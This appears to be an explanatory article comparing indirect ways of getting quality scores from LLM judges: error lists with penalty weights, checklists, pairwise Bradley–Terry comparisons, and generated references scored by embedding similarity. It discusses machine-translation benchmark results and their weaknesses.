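Most users of a commercial model can't retrain it with a new loss, but they can ask it to list errors, answer yes-or-no questions, choose between two texts or write its own version, and then have a program calculate the score. If LLMs judge quality well and are only bad at expressing it as a number, these methods should beat direct scoring by the same model.

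### Listing errors and adding up penalties

Under MQM, the scheme in which professional translators mark errors, the score follows from the number and severity of the errors. Kocmi and Federmann (2023), in *GEMBA-MQM*, had GPT-4 do the marking. Their prompt contains three annotated examples, the same ones for every language pair, and asks for each error's type and severity. A critical error prevents comprehension, a major one disrupts the flow but leaves the meaning understandable, and a minor one does neither. Junczys-Dowmunt (2025), in *GEMBA-MQM V2*, computes the penalty as

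25 × critical errors + 5 × major errors + 1 × minor errors,

except that a minor punctuation error costs only 0.1.

One of his examples is the headline "Siso's depictions of land, water center new gallery exhibition", about a painter. A machine translation system translated the end into German as "Wasserzentrum neuer Galerie", roughly "water centre of new gallery". In five of ten runs, GPT-4.1-mini found one major and one minor error, so the penalty was 5 + 1 = 6. *MITRA-Swarm* (2026), a study of translation from classical languages, subtracts the penalty from 100, which would give 94 here. Its judge also writes a total, but the researchers recalculate the score from the error list and keep the judge's total only for checking.

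The other five runs show the main new weakness, a score that shifts by 20 points each time the judge labels an error "critical" instead of "major". In three of these runs, the judge found a second major error, for a penalty of 11. In each of the other two, it found two critical errors, for penalties of 50 and 55.

Junczys-Dowmunt also found that LLMs often mark errors that aren't there. He therefore discards outliers, sorts the remaining penalties from lightest to heaviest and weights them by 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which gives 8.5 for the headline. On the 2024 WMT data, this raised the average agreement with human ratings slightly, from 0.716–0.723 for single runs to 0.728, but took ten times the computation.

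Kocmi and Federmann tested the error list on the same 2022 data as their earlier rating prompts. The table combines these results with their earlier ones for direct ratings. It shows how often each method, without a reference translation, ranked two translation systems in the same order as human experts did.

| Request | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Score from 0 to 100 | 86.9% | 87.6% |
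| Score from 0 to 100, with levels in between described | 87.6% | 89.1% |
| One to five stars | 84.3% | 89.1% |
| One of five quality labels in words | 62.0% | 91.2% |
| List of errors | 86.5% | 89.4% |

These percentages are consistent with a total of 274 system pairs. GPT-4 therefore ordered about five more pairs correctly when it listed errors than when it gave a plain 0–100 score, but only one more than when it gave star ratings. GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better listing errors than giving a plain score.

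A detail of the prompt mattered more than the switch to error lists. GPT-3.5 Turbo reached 89.8% with an earlier version that included an error type for local conventions, such as date and currency formats. Kocmi and Federmann removed this type because the model misused it. For example, it marked the word "Euros" as an error in a correct translation of a Czech sentence about an entrance fee. On Microsoft's internal test data, 32% of the errors the model marked were of this type.

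The 2025 WMT competition provides a newer comparison, though the models differ. Lavie and colleagues compared Junczys-Dowmunt's method with 12 general-purpose LLMs that they prompted for scores in the style of Error Span Annotation. The figures below are averages over 14 language pairs, and higher is better.

| Judge | Ranking systems | Ranking translations of one text |
|---|---|---|
| Error lists, GPT-4.1-mini, ten runs | 0.811 | 0.533 |
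| Direct scores, GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Direct scores, Claude 4 | 0.833 | 0.352 |

The error lists ranked single translations better, even though they came from a smaller model, but they ranked systems worse. Junczys-Dowmunt had also seen weaker system-level results, and suspects that the penalties don't average well across texts. Critical errors have a weight of 25, so a few doubtful ones can outweigh many small differences. Averaging the ten runs breaks ties, which may explain part of the advantage on single translations.

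Error lists also can't separate a correct translation from an excellent one, since both have a penalty of 0. Longer texts collect more penalties unless the program adjusts for length. An error that the judge misses adds no penalty. *Remedy-R* (2025) describes MQM-APE, a variant that addresses false or trivial errors. It uses a post-editing step to assess each error's impact and a verifier to discard the unimportant ones, but it cannot add errors that the judge missed.

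### Splitting quality into yes-or-no questions

A checklist replaces "How good is this?" with several narrower questions. In the simplest version, the score is the share of questions answered "yes". With *K* questions there are *K* + 1 possible scores, so ten questions give eleven levels although the model only ever chooses between two answers. If some questions matter more, the program can use weights:

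score = Σ *w*ₖ*a*ₖ / Σ *w*ₖ,

where *a*ₖ is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". *AutoChecklist* (2026), a software package with ten published checklist methods, supports both kinds of scoring.

Suppose a student is asked for the derivative of 2*x*² + 5*x* and answers 4*x* + 6 instead of 4*x* + 5. A checklist has five items: the answer applies the power rule to 2*x*², names the rule, shows its steps, uses the right variable and arrives at 4*x* + 5. The student's wrong answer meets the first four and scores 80%. If the last item has a weight of 6 and the others 1 each, the score falls to 40%. Without the last item, the score is 100%.

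Asking more questions also reduces random error, provided the judge's mistakes are independent. If the judge gets each of ten answers wrong 10% of the time, the share of "yes" answers has a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points from these mistakes. But if one misreading of the text affects all ten answers, asking ten questions is no better than asking one.

*Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) tested checklists with GPT-4o and seven open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters as judges. GPT-4o wrote the checklist questions using six methods, and each judge evaluated every item ten times. On 885 pairs of answers, six of the eight judges did worst without a checklist. Using a checklist only where a judge's ten verdicts disagreed made a statistically significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations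 of judge and method. It made no statistically significant difference on 250 single answers rated from 1 to 5.

The judges read the checklist, answered it and then gave the final verdict themselves, so the experiment tests whether the questions improve a model's own verdict. It provides little evidence about adding up the checklist answers to get a score. The null result for ratings is also weak evidence, because few answers were rated and the human experts agreed poorly with each other, with correlations of 0.35 and 0.52.

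Furuhashi and colleagues also removed checklist questions one at a time for one of the smallest judges, Qwen2.5 7B. In checklists that had lowered agreement with the human ratings, about 40% of the questions contributed to the drop, usually only slightly. Yet a manual review found more than 85% of these questions usable. Furuhashi and colleagues suspect that the human ratings were inconsistent. Another possibility is that the raters cared more about something else.

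### Choosing between two texts

In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two texts and picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model turns many such choices into a scale. It gives each text *i* a strength θᵢ and assumes that the judge prefers *i* to *j* with probability

*P*(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ)).

A program finds the strengths that make the observed choices most likely. Suppose that, over repeated runs, a judge prefers translation A to B in 8 of 10 comparisons and B to C in 7 of 10. The odds are 8/2 = 4 and 7/3 ≈ 2.33, so

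θ(A) − θ(B) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39 and θ(B) − θ(C) = ln 2.33 ≈ 0.85.

With C's score set to 0, B scores 0.85 and A scores 2.23. The model then predicts that A would beat C about 90% of the time, although the judge never compared them.

Only differences between strengths matter, so adding 10 to all three changes nothing. Three terrible translations and three excellent ones could receive the same strengths. To recover an absolute level, a researcher has to include some texts with known human ratings. The model also fails if one text wins every comparison, because that text's best-fitting strength is then infinite. Nor can it represent circular preferences, such as those Wang and colleagues report in *TrustJudge*, where a judge preferred A to B, B to C and C to A.

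Comparing every pair of texts takes many more requests than scoring each text directly. *(Towards) Scalable Reliable Automated Evaluation with Large Language Models* (2026) compares every pair in both orders, to cancel any preference for the first or second position, and converts the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. That takes *n*(*n* − 1) comparisons per judge, or 9,900 for 100 texts, against 100 requests for direct scoring. A Bradley–Terry model can work with a sample of the pairs, because it can relate two texts through their comparisons with other texts. Showing both orders is still worthwhile for judges that change their verdict when the answers swap places, which some do in more than a third of cases.

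The best evidence for comparisons comes from the GPT-5 experiment in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, which used the same 7,000 pairs of chatbot answers for both methods. The last row shows what share of the possible improvement over a random choice the judge achieved.

| Measure | Separate scores, 0–100 | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Correct when not tied | 75.2% | 81.1% |
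| Correct, with ties counted as half | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Improvement achieved | 21.1% | 61.2% |

When the separate scores tied but the reference labels favoured one answer, GPT-5 made a choice in 97.9% of cases and was correct about 78.5% of the time. Resolving these ties accounts for roughly 16 of the 20 percentage points gained in the third row, and better decisions on the other pairs account for the rest.

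The sample makes comparisons look somewhat better than they are, because 500 of the pairs contained a deliberately unhelpful answer and were very easy. The study also reports that comparisons did not always have an advantage when GPT-5 had to choose among four answers with a limited number of requests.

Forcing a choice between two answers can also turn a negligible preference into a clear winner. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini gave two sets of answers almost the same scores, with average gaps of 0.19 and 0.36 on a ten-point scale. In direct comparisons they still picked winners, and the winner often changed between runs, even on questions where the scores hardly differed. Allowing ties and repeating the comparison would reveal such weak preferences, though this takes more requests.

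### Writing a reference and measuring similarity

Cui argues that LLMs are better at writing translations than at scoring them, and proposes a method in three steps:

1. An LLM translates the source text.
2. A separate, smaller model turns this reference and the translation under test into vectors *a* and *b*.
3. The score is their cosine similarity, *a* · *b* / (|*a*| |*b*|).

With the two-dimensional vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the similarity is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Real vectors have hundreds of dimensions, but the calculation is the same.

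Cui compared this method with direct scores from an earlier study, using translations into English from five languages. The table gives Spearman correlations with human ratings, first for direct scoring and then for similarity to the reference.

| Model | Nepali | Estonian | Sinhala | Romanian | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 0.333 / 0.560 | 0.349 / 0.441 | 0.274 / 0.441 | 0.624 / 0.665 | 0.327 / 0.506 |
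| Llama 2 7B | 0.183 / 0.199 | 0.044 / 0.105 | 0.080 / 0.084 | 0.307 / 0.644 | 0.172 / 0.527 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 0.378 / 0.451 | 0.540 / 0.234 | 0.412 / 0.146 | 0.471 / 0.662 | 0.571 / 0.559 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.349 / 0.451 | 0.484 / 0.428 | 0.383 / 0.226 | 0.220 / 0.664 | 0.516 / 0.533 |
| Llama 2 13B / Llama 3 8B | 0.089 / 0.444 | 0.216 / 0.365 | 0.015 / 0.393 | 0.279 / 0.650 | 0.393 / 0.520 |

The last row, which has the largest improvements in the paper, is not a fair test because it changes both the method and the model. Llama 2 13B often failed to return a score, so Cui had the newer Llama 3 8B write the references but kept Llama 2 13B's direct scores as the baseline.

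In the other four rows, the reference method won 15 of 20 comparisons. Direct scoring was much better for OpenChat and Qwen on Estonian and Sinhala, and slightly better for OpenChat on Russian. The reference method depends on a model's ability to do the task rather than its ability to assign scores. On Romanian, all five models' references gave correlations between 0.644 and 0.665, so the choice of model hardly matters once a model translates well enough. On Sinhala, the correlations ranged from 0.084 to 0.441, probably because some models translate it badly.

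A second experiment compared the method with established metrics that need no reference. It covered Russian again, added Ukrainian, Czech and German, and used some newer models. Cui reports that the method had better average results on three of the four language pairs and set a new best for Ukrainian. But its correlations ranged only from 0.000 to 0.047, and those of the established metrics from −0.011 to 0.041. Even with 10,000 translations, a correlation near zero would have a standard error of about 0.01, so most of these differences mean little.

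Such low values for every method suggest a fault in the data or in how the experiment matched ratings to translations. Gemma's correlation on Russian was 0.506 in the first experiment and 0.000 in the second. COMETKiwi, an established metric, scored 0.002 on Russian–English in the second experiment, whereas Kocmi and Federmann list a Kendall correlation of 0.36 for it on English–Russian data from the same year's competition. The second experiment is therefore poor evidence for or against writing references.

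Embedding similarity also gives a lower score to a good translation that is worded differently from the reference, and the score may hardly change when one digit is wrong.

### Avoiding numbers or adding information

These methods change more than the form of the answer. An error list makes the model examine details before judging, a comparison gives it a second text, and a reference gives it a sample answer. To isolate the effect of avoiding numbers, a researcher would have to change only the form of the answer and keep the information and computation the same. Kocmi and Federmann's quality labels come closest, since the model makes one judgment whether it answers with a label or a 0–100 score. Switching from scores to labels raised GPT-4's accuracy from 87.6% to 91.2% but lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 86.9% to 62.0%, so avoiding numbers does not reliably help by itself.

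A reference answer helps even when the judge still gives a number. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), judges rated single answers from 1 to 5, and the researchers checked whether the answer people preferred got the higher score. Adding a reference answer to the prompt raised the average accuracy of 11 open models from 67.8% to 73.6%. The gain was smaller for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, from 80.0% to 81.7%, perhaps because stronger models need the reference less.

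The 2025 WMT results complicate this a little. One team submitted two versions of a metric based on OpenAI's o3, one with a reference and one without. The version with a reference was better at ranking translations of the same text, scoring 0.549 against 0.499. But Lavie and colleagues also report that it scored higher for Italian and Maasai, at 0.528 against 0.493, even though the organisers supplied no references for those languages, so something other than the human reference must have contributed.

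Human raters also benefit from comparisons. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025), raters who marked errors in two Chinese–English translations side by side reported more major accuracy errors than raters who saw one at a time. The proportions for English–German stayed about the same. A second translation can draw attention to a discrepancy that is easy to overlook in a single text, which would also help an LLM judge.

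On this evidence, most of the gain comes from giving the model extra information, asking a more specific question and breaking ties. Repeated runs add a little. No experiment described here compares all four methods on the same texts with one current frontier model, so their ranking could change.

Direct scores can also be useful when the judge is strong. In *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, Metzger (2026) had three LLMs translate 15,493 passages from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures, and had a panel of stronger models score the results without a reference. Checking the 10% of translations with the worst scores would have caught 81.6% of the major errors in a sample that LLMs had labelled using a human translation. When Metzger compared five warning signs with 500 labels of his own, the scores again performed best. The same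 scoring method worked clearly worse with judges from the same class as the translators.
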